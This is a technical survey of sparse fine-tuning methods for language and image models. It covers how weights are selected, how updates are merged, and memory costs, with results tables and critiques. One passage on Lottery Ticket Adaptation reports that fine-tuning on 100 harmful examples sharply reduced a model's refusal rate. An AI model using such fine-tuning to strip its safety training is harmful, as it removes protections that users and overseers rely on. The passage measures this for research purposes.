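One version of Child-Tuning uses the same empirical Fisher score as the FISH Mask but trains 10–30% of the weights, because it is meant to reduce overfitting on small datasets. In *Raise a Child in Large Language Model* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2021), it raised BERT-large's average on four small GLUE tasks from 78.4 to 79.9. The gain was 0.5 points on RoBERTa-large and 8.6 on ELECTRA-large, where ordinary fine-tuning had performed very poorly on CoLA.

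Their controls on BERT-large suggest that the choice of weights matters less at higher density. A random mask averaged 78.6, only 1.2 points below the Fisher mask, while the gap in Sung and colleagues' results on the same four tasks at 0.5% density was about 9 points. With a fifth of the weights available, almost any selection probably contains enough useful ones. Choosing the weights with the lowest Fisher scores still hurt performance, giving an average of 73.1.

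PaFi, by Liao and colleagues, chooses which weights to train without using any data. It trains the weights closest to zero in each matrix, along with the normalization layers, which rescale the signals inside the network. The rationale is that large weights hold general knowledge and should not be changed. At 0.5% density, PaFi matched full fine-tuning's score of 89.3 on RoBERTa-large. Direct evidence for choosing small weights is weaker. On RTE, training the smallest weights scored 88.8, random ones 84.5 and the largest 84.1, but on WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the largest scored slightly higher.

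PaFi trains weights that it regards as unimportant, but this doesn't contradict the Fisher approach, because a weight's size and its Fisher score measure different things. In the toy case, θ₁ and θ₃ are both zero, and θ₁ has the highest Fisher score of the three weights. In an audit, anyone with the pretrained model can recompute PaFi's mask in seconds and check that no weight outside it has changed.

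### When a score from the starting point misleads

The Fisher score describes the model near its pretrained weights, so it should become less reliable as training moves further from them. Suppose part of a network computes a·b·x, with a = 0 and b = 5. At the start, the derivative is 5x for a and 0 for b, so b gets the lowest possible score. Once a has moved to 0.2, the derivative for b is 0.2x and changing b would help, but a fixed mask has already frozen it. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng prove in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher* (2026) that a low Fisher score keeps the expected gradient small, but only for a single step.

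The weakness of a fixed mask is clear when training from scratch, because the weights move a long way. On CIFAR-10 at 0.5% density, Sung and colleagues reached 78.5% accuracy with a fixed FISH Mask and 90.5% when they recomputed it after every pass through the training data. Part of that gain must come from the higher final density of a changing mask, which lets more weights change by the end of training.

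Fine-tuning moves the weights less than training from scratch does, but predictions of which weights are best to train still become less accurate as training continues. In *One Algorithm, Two Goals*, Chen, Yang and Wu (2026) scored 64 masks for fine-tuning the language model Llama-3.2-3B to write code, then trained with each mask to measure how much it helped. Their score multiplies each weight's gradient on the training data by its gradient on validation data. When they computed it at the pretrained weights, its rank correlation with the actual gains was 0.33 after 10 training steps and 0.12 after 1,000 (1 would be a perfect ranking and 0 no better than chance). Computing it after a short warm-up raised these figures to 0.61 and 0.35.

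Computing Fisher masks after a warm-up made little difference. At 5% density, the FISH Mask scored 45.3 on a combined measure of coding and retained abilities, and those computed after the warm-up scored between 45.2 and 45.6. A mask based on the product of the training and validation gradients scored 46.5. Unlike a square, this product is negative when the two gradients have opposite signs, so the mask can avoid those weights. This method also accounted for which older abilities the model should keep, which may explain some of the gain.

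### A 2026 use: resisting adversarial images

Adversarial examples are images with changes too small for a person to notice that make an image classifier give a wrong answer. Adversarial training counters them by fine-tuning the classifier on such images. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, do this with a fixed mask. They run one pass of adversarial training and score each weight by the average absolute size of its gradient, which is much like the empirical Fisher without the squaring. They then train only the top 5% of weights in the attention and feed-forward matrices. In ViT-B, an image model, they train 3.1 million of the 85.2 million weights, a density of 3.6%.

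The results below are for CIFAR-10, with accuracy on ordinary images and under a standard 20-step attack:

| ViT-B training | Ordinary images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 96.3% | 0.0% |
| All weights | 85.0% | 43.6% |
| LoRA | 79.5% | 41.6% |
| Mask from adversarial gradients | 82.6% | 44.4% |
| Mask from ordinary gradients | 54.3% | 25.4% |
| Mask of the largest weights | 38.3% | 22.2% |
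| Random mask | 52.3% | 11.9% |

On two other models, the adversarial mask scored lower than full adversarial training under the same attack, by 1.1 points on ViT-S and 2.0 points on Swin-B. The mask saves some memory (peak use on ViT-B was 5.6 GiB instead of 6.6) but, like other masks of this kind, it doesn't save time.

The gap between the masks is very large, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the selected weights are specific to robustness. Their comparison probably exaggerates the difference. They used stochastic gradient descent, in which the size of a step is proportional to the gradient, and kept the same learning rates for every mask. The top 5% of weights accounted for 68% of the total adversarial gradient, so training with a random mask means taking much smaller steps as well as changing different weights. A higher learning rate for the random mask might have closed part of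 the gap.

The mask also went out of date quickly. When Wang and colleagues recomputed the scores after ten passes, only 56% of the top weights were in the original mask, and the figure was about the same at the end of training. They suggest that the fixed mask still worked because a much smaller core of weights provides most of the benefit, and a 1% mask did reach 43.7% under attack. Another possibility is that many different sets of high-gradient weights would have worked equally well.

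## Lottery-ticket sparse fine-tuning: retraining the weights that moved most

Lottery-ticket sparse fine-tuning (LT-SFT) first fine-tunes the whole model and uses the result only to choose a mask, whereas the FISH Mask chooses weights before any of them has changed. Ansell and colleagues developed LT-SFT in 2021 to transfer skills from one language to another.

### Train, rank, reset and retrain

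The method fine-tunes the model twice from the same starting point:

1. Fine-tune every weight on the new data.
2. Measure how far each weight has moved from its pretrained value, and set the mask to 1 for the K weights that moved furthest.
3. Reset every weight to its pretrained value.
4. Fine-tune again with the mask, so that only those K weights can change.

Suppose a model has four weights and the first round moves them by 0.01, −0.30, 0.02 and 0.15. With K = 2, the mask selects the second and fourth. The second round might move these two by −0.26 and 0.19, which makes δ = (0, −0.26, 0, 0.19). These values differ from the first round's because the second round trains the chosen weights without the small changes in the others. Guo and colleagues' magnitude-pruning baseline used the same ranking but continued from the fine-tuned values instead of resetting them.

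LT-SFT leaves the unselected weights at their pretrained values, whereas the original lottery ticket procedure sets them to zero. It also ranks weights by how far they moved during fine-tuning, while Frankle and Carbin rank them by final size. Ranking by final size would work poorly here. As Ruder and colleagues explain, fine-tuned weights stay close to their pretrained values, so this ranking selects much the same weights whatever the task.

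### Adding a language to a task

Ansell and colleagues worked with mBERT and XLM-R, two models pretrained on text in about a hundred languages. For each language they trained a language update on unlabelled text, by hiding words and having the model predict them. For each task they trained a task update on labelled English data. Task training started from the model with the English update already added, and they subtracted that update afterwards:

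δ_task = θ′ − (θ + δ_English)

To parse sentences in Buryat, a Mongolic language, they then used θ + δ_task + δ_Buryat. For example, if a weight has a pretrained value of 0.50 and an English update of +0.03, and task training moves it from 0.53 to 0.60, its task update is +0.07. Adding this task update and a Buryat update of −0.02 to the pretrained value gives 0.55. No training run used this combination of values, so only a test can show whether it works.

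The test covered 35 languages and four tasks, with no labelled training data in any of the target languages. Part-of-speech tagging and dependency parsing (finding which word each word depends on) were tested on the same sixteen languages, recognizing names on nine African languages, and judging whether one sentence follows from another on ten indigenous languages of the Americas. The first three tasks used mBERT and the last used XLM-R. Each language update changed 7.6 million weights, which is 4.3% of the weights in mBERT and 2.8% in XLM-R. Task updates worked best at the largest size tried, 8.0% of the weights in mBERT and 5.1% in XLM-R.

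The main baseline was MAD-X, which stacks a task adapter on a language adapter. The parsing score below is LAS, the share of words for which the parser finds both the right parent word and the right grammatical relation.

| Method | Tagging | Parsing (LAS) | Names (F1) | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LT-SFT | 71.1 | 37.8 | 71.7 | 51.4 |
| Random selection | 69.2 | 33.9 | – | – |
| MAD-X | 68.6 | 34.1 | 69.9 | 49.5 |
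| BitFit | 58.1 | 23.9 | 54.9 | 38.3 |
| LT-SFT without a language update | 51.3 | 19.9 | 55.3 | 39.9 |

LT-SFT had the best average on every task. But random selection roughly matched MAD-X, and it achieved about 90% of LT-SFT's gain in tagging and nearly 80% in parsing, measured against using no language update. Tuning the learning rate for random masks might narrow the gap with LT-SFT. BitFit probably scored low because the biases it trains make up only 0.047% of mBERT.

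The benefit of selection also varied by language. In tagging, LT-SFT beat random selection by 8.8 points on Erzya and 7.6 on North Sami, but lost to it by 5.6 on Uyghur. It also lost slightly on Arabic, Japanese and Chinese, which have plenty of text in mBERT's pretraining data. BitFit had the best average tagging score on those three. Selection seems to matter more when the model has a lot to learn, though Uyghur is an exception, since mBERT had not seen it, Erzya or North Sami in pretraining. Training data mattered more than the selection rule: when Ansell and colleagues trained the parser on eleven languages instead of English alone, LT-SFT's LAS rose from 37.8 to 47.6.

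### What distance moved measures

Ranking weights by how far they moved didn't work for language updates at first. Models like mBERT use one embedding matrix twice, at the input and at the output, where it produces a score for each word. Ansell and colleagues found that the vast majority of the most-moved weights were in this matrix, and that masks concentrated there hurt task performance. They fixed this by splitting the matrix into separate input and output copies and freezing the output copy. They suspect the matrix's weights moved so far because they are close to the output.

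Distance moved therefore depends partly on where a weight is in the network, and is an unreliable measure of importance. Suppose one weight has a Fisher score of 0.01 and moves by 0.1, while another has a score of 4 and moves by 0.02. Using the approximation from the Fisher score, ½Fδ², the first changes the model's outputs by 0.00005 and the second by 0.0008. LT-SFT would pick the first because it moved five times as far, even though the second changed the outputs 16 times as much.

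When Ansell and colleagues excluded the matrix that had moved most, the method selected other weights that worked better. The original list of most-moved weights was therefore a poor guide to where the model could learn a new language.

### Does sparsity prevent interference?

Ansell and colleagues argue that sparse updates combine well because they seldom change the same weights. To test this, they trained language and task updates at densities from 5% to 100% and tried every combination on five languages for parsing and five for named-entity recognition. Performance fell markedly once densities rose above about 30%.

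Two random masks of density d share a fraction d² of all the weights. At 5% density they share 0.25%, or about 0.4 million of mBERT's 177 million weights. At 30% they share 9%, or about 16 million. A sixfold increase in density produces 36 times as much overlap. Each update shares 5% of its own weights with the other in the first case and 30% in the second.

The fall in performance is consistent with this arithmetic but doesn't prove that overlap caused it. Denser updates also have more capacity to overfit, which Ansell and colleagues acknowledge as another possible explanation. Varying the overlap while holding density fixed would separate the two explanations, but they left that to later work.

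Real masks may also overlap more or less than random ones would. Ansell and colleagues found little overlap between their language masks for most pairs, the exception being Mandarin and Cantonese. They warn that a small overlap doesn't show that two languages rely on separate parts of the network. A pretrained model may contain many equally good sets of weights to retrain, and the procedure may pick among them more or less at random.

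*Localize-and-Stitch* (2024) reports that the masks for eight image tasks, each covering 1% of the weights, together covered about 7%. Eight random masks would cover 1 − 0.99⁸, or 7.7%, so the masks overlapped about as much as expected by chance, or slightly more.

Even updates with no weights in common can interfere. Suppose part of a network computes a·b·x, with a = b = 1. One update raises a to 1.5 and another raises b to 1.5. Each alone adds 0.5x to the output, but together they add 1.25x, because each weight's effect depends on the other.

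Arnob, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Sparse Adapters for Scalable Merging of Parameter Efficient Experts*, fine-tuned Phi-3-mini, a language model with 3.8 billion weights, separately on 20 tasks. Each task's mask covered 10% of the weights in the attention matrices they trained. They then merged the 20 updates, averaging the changes wherever several tasks had changed the same weight. The average Rouge-L score, which measures overlap with a reference answer, fell from 77.5 for the separate models to 51.4 for the merged one, a loss of about a third.

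To find the source of the loss, they applied the merged changes only inside each task's own mask. This alone lowered the original score by 20.6%. Adding the other tasks' changes outside the mask lowered it by another 13.1%. So overlap caused most of the loss, but more than a third came from changes to weights that the task had never selected. With 20 tasks, even sparse masks overlap. If the masks were random, 86% of the weights in any one of them would also be in at least one of the other 19.

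The merged sparse updates still scored higher than merged LoRA updates (46.0) or a plain average of fully fine-tuned models (45.3). Part of that advantage may come from the averaging method, because the sparse merge kept the whole change when only one task changed a weight, while the plain average divided every change by 20. TIES, a merging method that drops small changes and resolves conflicts in direction by majority vote, reached 50.2 with the fully fine-tuned models.

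Choosing weights by how far they moved also worked less well for merging than for training. When Arnob and colleagues chose their masks this way, the separate models scored 77.3, almost the same as with their best rule, but the merged model scored only 47.4. On ten tasks not used to train any of the updates, the merged model scored 36.5, against 43.0 with the best rule.

### Lottery Ticket Adaptation

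In *Lottery Ticket Adaptation*, Panda, Isik and colleagues (2024) applied the same sequence of training, ranking, resetting and retraining to Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, models about 40 times the size of mBERT. Their method, LoTA, uses a density of 10%, which they call 90% sparsity. On Mistral-7B, LoTA matched full fine-tuning at following instructions. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the answers from both models to its own 19.0% of the time, compared with 15.3% for LoRA. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, LoTA scored 59.3%, full fine-tuning 59.8% and LoRA 57.0%.

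At 1% density the instruction score fell to 13.1. It rose to 17.4 when Panda and colleagues first trained a 10% update and then chose the 1% from the weights that moved most in that run. This suggests that the lower score was due more to the first choice of mask than to the small number of weights. A random mask at 10% density lowered the instruction score by about 20%, which would put it level with LoRA. Panda and colleagues took LoTA's learning rate directly from full fine-tuning, so they did not tune it for the random mask.

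They also trained models on one task after another. When both rounds used full fine-tuning, first on instructions and then on a mixture of reasoning, mathematics and database queries, the instruction score fell from 19.0 to 0.5. When the first round used LoTA instead, the score was 11.5. It reached 15.9 with a variant called LoTTO, which barred the second round from changing any weight that the first had changed. Keeping the two rounds to separate weights therefore helped, but it can't be the whole explanation, since most of the benefit remained even when the second round could change every weight.

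LoTTO also slowed the loss of safety training. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples reduced the share of harmful requests that the model refused from 93% to 19% with full fine-tuning, and to 63% with LoTA followed by LoTTO. Panda and colleagues don't present this as a defence, because anyone who has the weights can ignore the mask.

The results for merging were mixed. Panda and colleagues used TIES to combine the instruction model with a model for GSM8K, a model for summarizing conversations, or both. Each cell gives the instruction score first and the score on the other task or tasks second:

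| Merged with the instruction model | Before merging | Full fine-tuning | LoTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 19.0 / 59.8 | 6.9 / 59.1 | 15.1 / 58.4 |
| Summarizing | 19.0 / 52.0 | 8.1 / 47.0 | 15.4 / 52.7 |
| Both | 19.0 / 55.9 | 7.6 / 49.7 | 13.1 / 46.6 |

LoTA preserved far more of the ability to follow instructions than full fine-tuning did. But Panda and colleagues chose merge settings for the fully fine-tuned models that favoured the second task, which exaggerates the difference. In the three-way merge, LoTA did worse than full fine-tuning on mathematics and summarizing. Panda and colleagues also report that masks for different tasks overlap significantly, so the 1% overlap expected by chance for two masks at this density is an underestimate.

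### Merging models trained by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning often leaves most of a model's stored weights unchanged without any mask, partly because the number format rounds small changes away. If sparse changes combine well in general, these models should be easy to merge. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, found the opposite. They studied published models trained on mathematics or code with rewards from automatic checks of the answer, and compared them with models trained on worked examples (supervised fine-tuning). The table gives accuracy on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of harder problems, for models that all started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

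| Model | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 86.0% | 71.5% |
| Two reinforcement learning models | 87.3%, 90.8% | 72.5%, 80.1% |
| Average of their weights | 82.4% | 63.0% |
| Two supervised models | 86.8%, 86.2% | 71.5%, 45.5% |
| Average of their weights | 94.2% | 71.9% |

Merging the two reinforcement learning models produced a model that scored below the base model on both tests. One of the two supervised models had fallen far below the base on MATH, and the gain from averaging them only brought the score back to the base level. On GSM8K, the merged supervised model beat both of the models it was made from. In a smaller pair of supervised models, averaging lowered the MATH score, so supervised training doesn't guarantee a good merge.

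Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to updates that are nearly orthogonal, meaning that their directions in weight space are almost unrelated. This can't fully explain the failure, because two updates with no weights in common are always exactly orthogonal, and Ansell and colleagues hoped to get close to having no overlap. The updates also shared more weights than chance would predict. The two reinforcement learning models in the table had densities of 14.3% and 23.3%, so random masks would have shared 3.3% of all weights, but the measured overlap was 11.5%. In about half of the shared weights, the two changes had opposite signs.

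These conflicts seem to cause a good part of the damage. Wu and colleagues designed a merging method that resolves each conflict by keeping only the change from the model with the higher Fisher score at that weight. It raised the merged model's scores to 86.6% on GSM8K and 70.8% on MATH, compared with 82.9% and 63.5% without the Fisher step.

Conflicts explain less about the result of merging two smaller models, one trained on mathematics and one on code. The changes had opposite signs in only 1.9% of all weights, about a tenth of those that both models had changed. The models scored 32.9% and 36.6% on HumanEval, a programming test, but the model made by averaging their weights scored 15.2%. An auditor who checked every changed weight for conflicts would have had little reason to expect this drop.

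The study contradicts the general claim that changes combine well because they are sparse. It is weaker evidence against LT-SFT, which changed a much smaller share of the weights and trained each task update on top of a language update. The study also doesn't show that sparsity itself causes the harm, because the supervised and reinforcement learning models also differed in their training data and in who trained them. Among the three pairs of 7B reinforcement learning models, the pair that lost most from averaging included a model with 53% of its weights changed, the densest update of any reinforcement learning model in the study.

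## Sparse fine-tuning of models with billions of weights

LoTA worked well on models with 7 and 8 billion weights, but its first round trains every weight and so needs as much memory as full fine-tuning. To use sparse updates on cheaper hardware, researchers had to find a mask without training all the weights.

### Where the memory goes

Adam, the usual optimizer in these experiments, keeps two running averages for every weight it trains, one of the gradient and one of its square. Llama-7B, a language model from Meta, has 6.74 billion weights. In bf16, a 16-bit number format, each weight takes two bytes and its gradient another two, while the averages usually take four bytes each. That makes 12 bytes per weight, or 81 billion bytes for the whole model.

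The program also stores activations, the intermediate results that the backward pass needs. Song, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse is Enough in Fine-tuning Pre-trained Large Language Models*, give these totals for Llama-7B, in GiB (about 1.07 billion bytes each):

| | Training all weights | Training 5% of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 12.55 | 12.55 |
| Gradients | 12.55 | 0.63 |
| Adam's averages | 50.21 | 2.51 |
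| Activations | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Total | 76.12 | 16.50 |

The activations take little memory because the program uses gradient checkpointing, which recomputes most of them during the backward pass. Without it, they take 35.72 GiB, and the totals rise to 111 GiB for the full run and 51 GiB for the sparse run. The sparse column also leaves out the positions of the 337 million trained weights, which would add about 1.3 GiB at four bytes each. With checkpointing, the sparse run still fits on a 24 GB consumer graphics card even after adding these positions, while the full run nearly fills an 80 GB data-centre card.

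The older sparse methods lose most of this saving. Diff pruning trains two numbers per weight, so Adam's averages alone would take about 100 GiB. The FISH Mask needs a score for every weight, which takes 25 GiB at four bytes per score, on top of the weights. LT-SFT needs everything in the left-hand column during its first round.

### SpIEL: dropping and regrowing positions

*Scaling Sparse Fine-Tuning to Large Language Models*, from the group that developed LT-SFT, introduces SpIEL (Sparse Iterative Efficient Learning), a method that avoids arrays of this size. For each matrix, SpIEL stores a list of positions and a list of changes, like the pairs (2, +0.2) and (7, −0.1) for the toy matrix. It adds the changes to the frozen weights just before the model uses the matrix. In the backward pass, it computes the gradient of one matrix at a time, keeps the entries at the listed positions and discards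 the rest. The extra memory therefore grows with the number of trained weights rather than the size of the model.

The list of positions changes during training:

1. Fill the list with random positions and set every change to zero.
2. Train the changes for 20 steps.
3. Drop the positions whose weights have moved least, and reset those weights to their pretrained values.
4. Fill the empty places with frozen weights that a regrowth rule selects, then return to step 2.

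The first swap replaces the whole list, because the starting positions were random. Later swaps replace at most 20% of it, and this share falls steadily to zero by the end of training. If the toy matrix's list held (2, +0.2) and (7, −0.01), SpIEL would drop position 7, return that weight to −0.4, and perhaps add position 6 with a change of 0. Because SpIEL resets dropped weights, the final density can't exceed the budget, however many positions the list has held.

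SpIEL has two regrowth rules. One of them, SpIEL-AG (for "accumulated gradients"), selects as many candidates in each matrix as the matrix has trained weights, choosing those with the largest gradients on one batch. It then averages the candidates' gradients over five steps and grows those with the largest averages. Averaging makes the choice less erratic, because a batch may contain only one or two examples when memory is short.

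SpIEL-MA, for "momentum approximation", uses even less memory. It replaces Adam with SM3, an optimizer that keeps one running total of squared gradients for each row of a matrix and one for each column. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, that is 8,192 numbers instead of Adam's 33.6 million. SpIEL-MA then estimates the importance of the weight in row i and column j from the row total rᵢ and the column total cⱼ:

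(rᵢ cⱼ)^(1/4)

This estimate is crude. Suppose the gradients in a 2 by 2 matrix are 9 and 4 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. The squared gradients then total 81 and 16 for both the rows and the columns. The formula correctly gives 9 and 4 on the diagonal but gives 6 for the other two entries, so SpIEL-MA would grow two weights with zero gradient before the one with a gradient of 4.

The table shows results for Llama 2 with 7 billion weights after training on Tülu v2, a set of 326,000 instruction-following examples. MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, BBH has 23 difficult reasoning tasks, and TyDiQA has reading questions in 11 languages.

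| Test | Before | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | SpIEL-AG | SpIEL-MA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 45.8 | 51.3 | 51.3 | 51.5 | 49.5 |
| GSM8K | 13.0 | 34.5 | 22.0 | 23.0 | 16.5 |
| BBH | 40.6 | 45.3 | 43.8 | 44.8 | 44.7 |
| TyDiQA | 50.9 | 56.5 | 58.0 | 59.4 | 56.7 |
| HumanEval | 13.5 | 22.6 | 15.5 | 17.1 | 15.3 |

SpIEL-AG narrowly beat LoRA on all five tests. The GSM8K test used only 200 questions, so a one-point lead means two more correct answers. But on the 13-billion-weight model, LoRA was ahead on three of the five tests.

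Both methods had the same budgets of trained weights, and both did best with the largest budget tried, which was rank 64 for LoRA and a density of 2.3% for SpIEL. On the 7B model, both also did best at the highest learning rate in the search, 0.0001, so either might have improved with a higher one. SpIEL's developers also tuned its weight decay, which they did not do for LoRA.

Full fine-tuning was far ahead on mathematics and programming. Another group had trained those fully fine-tuned models on texts of up to 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of 2,048, which may explain part of the gap. On a smaller dataset, where SpIEL's developers ran full fine-tuning themselves, it scored 50.5 on MMLU, compared with 50.7 for SpIEL-AG and 49.3 for LoRA. However, they took the learning rate for full fine-tuning from earlier work without tuning it.

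Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) have since applied the idea to pruning. In *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely*, they remove 90% of a model's weights in stages while repairing the damage with a small sparse update whose positions can change. They applied this to models with up to 70 billion weights, but the method still stores one number for every weight.

### Early gradients: SIFT and RoSA

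SIFT, which Song and colleagues propose, has a simpler rule. It computes the gradient on the first batch of training examples, picks the weights whose gradients have the largest absolute values, and trains only those for the rest of training. They justify this by pointing out that gradients are spread unevenly in a pretrained model. In one layer of RoBERTa-large, 1% of the entries accounted for 99% of the size of the gradient.

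When each trained 320 million parameters on Llama-7B, SIFT and LoRA both scored 40.7 on MMLU, against 42.0 for full fine-tuning. On the 33B model, LoRA scored slightly higher on MMLU (55.9 against 55.7), and SIFT scored higher on HumanEval (24.1 against 21.6). The two methods tied at 88.6 on GLUE with RoBERTa-large, but Song and colleagues took that LoRA score from the original LoRA paper.

Nikdan, Tabesh and colleagues (2024) observed that the difference vector from full fine-tuning is close to low-rank but not exactly so. Their method, *RoSA*, combines a sparse update with a low-rank one. Suppose the ideal change to a 3 by 3 matrix is the LoRA example from earlier, with 0.5 added to the top right entry. No rank-one update can express this, and a sparse update would need all nine entries. The six numbers of the LoRA update plus one sparse entry express it exactly.

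To choose the weights for its sparse part, RoSA first trains LoRA alone for 64 batches. It then computes gradients for all the weights on 32 examples, sums them (or their squares, whichever works better), and selects the weights with the largest totals in each matrix. These large gradients should show what the low-rank part has failed to learn. Training then restarts with both parts active.

The table gives GSM8K scores for Llama 2 7B after two or three passes through the training data. Full fine-tuning scored 38.8.

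| Trained numbers | LoRA | Best version of RoSA | Sparse update alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 million | 37.8 | 37.5 | 29.5 |
| 82 million | 36.2 | 38.6 | 29.9 |
| 164 million | 35.5 | 38.4 | 37.2 |

Nikdan and colleagues tuned the learning rates of LoRA and of the sparse update separately. But they tried three ways of dividing each budget between RoSA's two parts, so RoSA had three chances to score well and LoRA had one. RoSA's results also varied a good deal, with two versions on the same budget scoring 77.6 and 89.7 on a task of writing database queries.

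When the weights are chosen seems to matter. After one pass through the data, RoSA's mask scored 32.2 on GSM8K, while a mask chosen from gradients taken before any training scored 30.1, no better than a random mask. A mask chosen from the result of full fine-tuning scored 33.7.

For an auditor, RoSA gives up the main attraction of a sparse update, because its low-rank part changes nearly every weight, as LoRA does.

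### LIFT and principal weights

In *LIFT the Veil for the Truth*, Liu, Pang and colleagues (2025) select weights by their size in a simplified version of each matrix. Their method, LIFT, uses the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one patterns ordered by strength. Keeping the strongest r patterns gives W′, the closest matrix of rank r. LIFT finds the largest entries of W′ by absolute value and trains the weights at those positions in the original matrix. Liu and colleagues call these the principal weights.

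A small example shows how this differs from picking the largest weights:

```
     W                W′ (rank 1)

 2   2   0            2   2   0
 2   2   0            2   2   0
 0   0   3            0   0   0
```

The block of 2s forms a pattern of strength 4, and the lone 3 forms one of strength 3. The rank-one version keeps only the block, so LIFT selects the four 2s and leaves out the 3, the largest weight in the matrix. In Llama 2's feed-forward layers, only about 5% of the weights LIFT selected would also have been selected by size. Two unrelated selections of about 5% of the weights would overlap by the same amount.

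Liu and colleagues tested whether principal weights matter by adding small random noise to them. Llama 2 normally completes "Madrid is located in the country of" with "Spain". Adding noise to enough principal weights reduced the probability of that answer to zero, while the same noise in weights chosen by other rules had little effect. The researchers take this as evidence that principal weights hold the model's knowledge. But noise at LIFT's positions also had an unusually large effect on how strongly a matrix can stretch its input, even in random matrices, which hold no knowledge. Part of the sensitivity therefore probably comes from how the selected positions are arranged.

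On seven arithmetic tests, LIFT averaged 73.7 with Llama 2 7B, against 72.9 for LoRA and 72.8 for full fine-tuning. With Llama 3 8B, the averages were 81.8, 79.4 and 80.2, respectively. Liu and colleagues tried five budgets each for LIFT and LoRA and reported the one with the best test score. Full fine-tuning has only one budget, so its results did not benefit from this selection. At equal budgets on Llama 2 7B, LIFT was ahead of LoRA at the two largest, level at the smallest and slightly behind at the two in between.

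LIFT also did better than the earlier sparse methods. On GSM8K with Llama-3.2-3B, it scored 46.5, compared with 43.8 for SpIEL and 44.5 for full fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues searched the same learning rates and budgets for both sparse methods. LIFT's two-point lead over full fine-tuning on GPQA Diamond with a 1.5B model is much weaker than it looks, because it amounts to only four of the benchmark's 198 graduate-level science questions.

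LIFT recomputes its mask during training because W′ changes as the weights do. Unlike SpIEL, it doesn't reset the weights that leave the mask, so the finished update can be denser than 5%. Liu and colleagues suggest fixing the mask at the start, or letting it grow only to a set limit, if the update must be a known size.

### Super-Tuning: a score borrowed from pruning

LIFT favours large entries, but some of the best results in a 2026 comparison came from the smallest weights. Ilin, Zmushko and Richtárik (2026), in *Super-Tuning*, start from Wanda, a pruning method that scores a weight by its size times the strength of the signal it receives:

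Aᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖

Here ‖Xⱼ‖ measures the total strength of input j over a sample of text. Setting a single weight to zero would change the layer's output by exactly that weight's score. A weight of 0.5 with an input strength of 0.1 scores 0.05, while a weight of 0.1 with an input strength of 2 scores 0.2. Wanda would therefore delete the larger weight first. The fine-tuning method Super trains the weights that Wanda would delete. Supra divides the same budget between those weights and LoRA.

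Ilin and colleagues fine-tuned models with each method on 17,000 mathematics problems and tested them on six sets of arithmetic questions. All the methods except full fine-tuning trained nearly the same number of parameters, about 5.6 million on the 1B model and 21 million on the 8B model. The researchers chose each method's learning rate from eight values by comparing the loss on held-out examples.

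| Method | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 65.7 | 74.9 |
| LoRA | 61.1 | 73.2 |
| RoSA | 57.6 | 75.2 |
| SIFT (largest gradients) | 45.8 | 76.3 |
| Random weights | 54.1 | 77.8 |
| Smallest weights | 59.3 | 79.0 |
| Super | 55.5 | 72.7 |
| Best version of Supra | 62.2 | 79.1 |

The activation-aware score didn't help when used alone. Training the smallest weights, as PaFi does, beat Super by almost 4 points on the 1B model and 6 on the 8B model. The best 8B version of Supra also used weight size instead of the Wanda score, and it matched training the smallest weights without LoRA.

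This comparison is fairer than most because each method had its own learning rate. SIFT worked best at 0.0001, while training the smallest weights or random weights worked best at 0.001. Ilin and colleagues suggest that low-scoring weights tolerate larger steps because the model's existing abilities depend less on them. But each result comes from a single run, and Ilin and colleagues report the better of two training lengths by test score. They also tried more versions of Supra than of the other methods, so its one-point lead over LoRA on the 1B model may not mean much.

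### Gated sparse adapters

Unlike the original lottery tickets, LT-SFT involves no lucky draw, because its difference vector always starts at zero. Retault and Berreby (2025), in *Random Initialization of Gated Sparse Adapters*, add one. They give every weight a random starting change and multiply these changes by a gate α, a single trainable number that starts at one millionth:

W = W₀ + α ΔW

The changes to the weights start at small random values, so the model begins almost exactly at its pretrained weights W₀. After each round of training, the method discards the changes that have switched sign and the smallest of the rest, resets the remaining changes to their random starting values, and trains again. The final density is 3.46%.

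SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion weights, learned to recognize handwritten digits from images written out as rows of numbers. Its accuracy rose from chance to 99% before any pruning. The sparse versions lost less of their earlier abilities than QLoRA, a form of LoRA that stores the frozen weights in four bits, but performed about the same as a random mask of equal density. The comparison with QLoRA is hard to interpret because four-bit storage alone cut the model's GSM8K score from 43.7% to 19.9%. The method starts with a change for every weight, so it saves no memory compared with full fine-tuning.

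### Memory and speed in practice

Ilin and colleagues measured actual memory use and speed for Llama-3-8B on one data-centre card:

| Method | Peak memory | Training steps per second | Saved file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 77.9 GiB | 1.71 | 15.0 GiB |
| LoRA | 54.9 GiB | 2.04 | 80 MiB |
| Smallest weights | 46.2 GiB | 2.25 | 160 MiB |
| SIFT | 78.5 GiB | 1.87 | 400 MiB |

Training the smallest weights used 16% less memory than LoRA and ran 10% faster. The file was twice as large as LoRA's because it also stores the positions of the trained weights, which a budget based on the number of trained values doesn't count. SIFT used as much memory as full fine-tuning because the tested implementation needed the gradients of all the weights. Song and colleagues had designed SIFT to discard most of each gradient as soon as the program computes it, so the memory saving depends heavily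 on the implementation.

SpIEL has no consistent advantage over LoRA either. On the 7B model without gradient checkpointing, SpIEL-AG needed 34 GB and LoRA 40 GB. With checkpointing, SpIEL-AG needed 20 GB and LoRA 18 GB. When both methods also stored the frozen weights in four bits, SpIEL-AG needed 13 GB and LoRA 8 GB. SpIEL-AG was also 5% to 10% slower than LoRA in the runs without four-bit storage.

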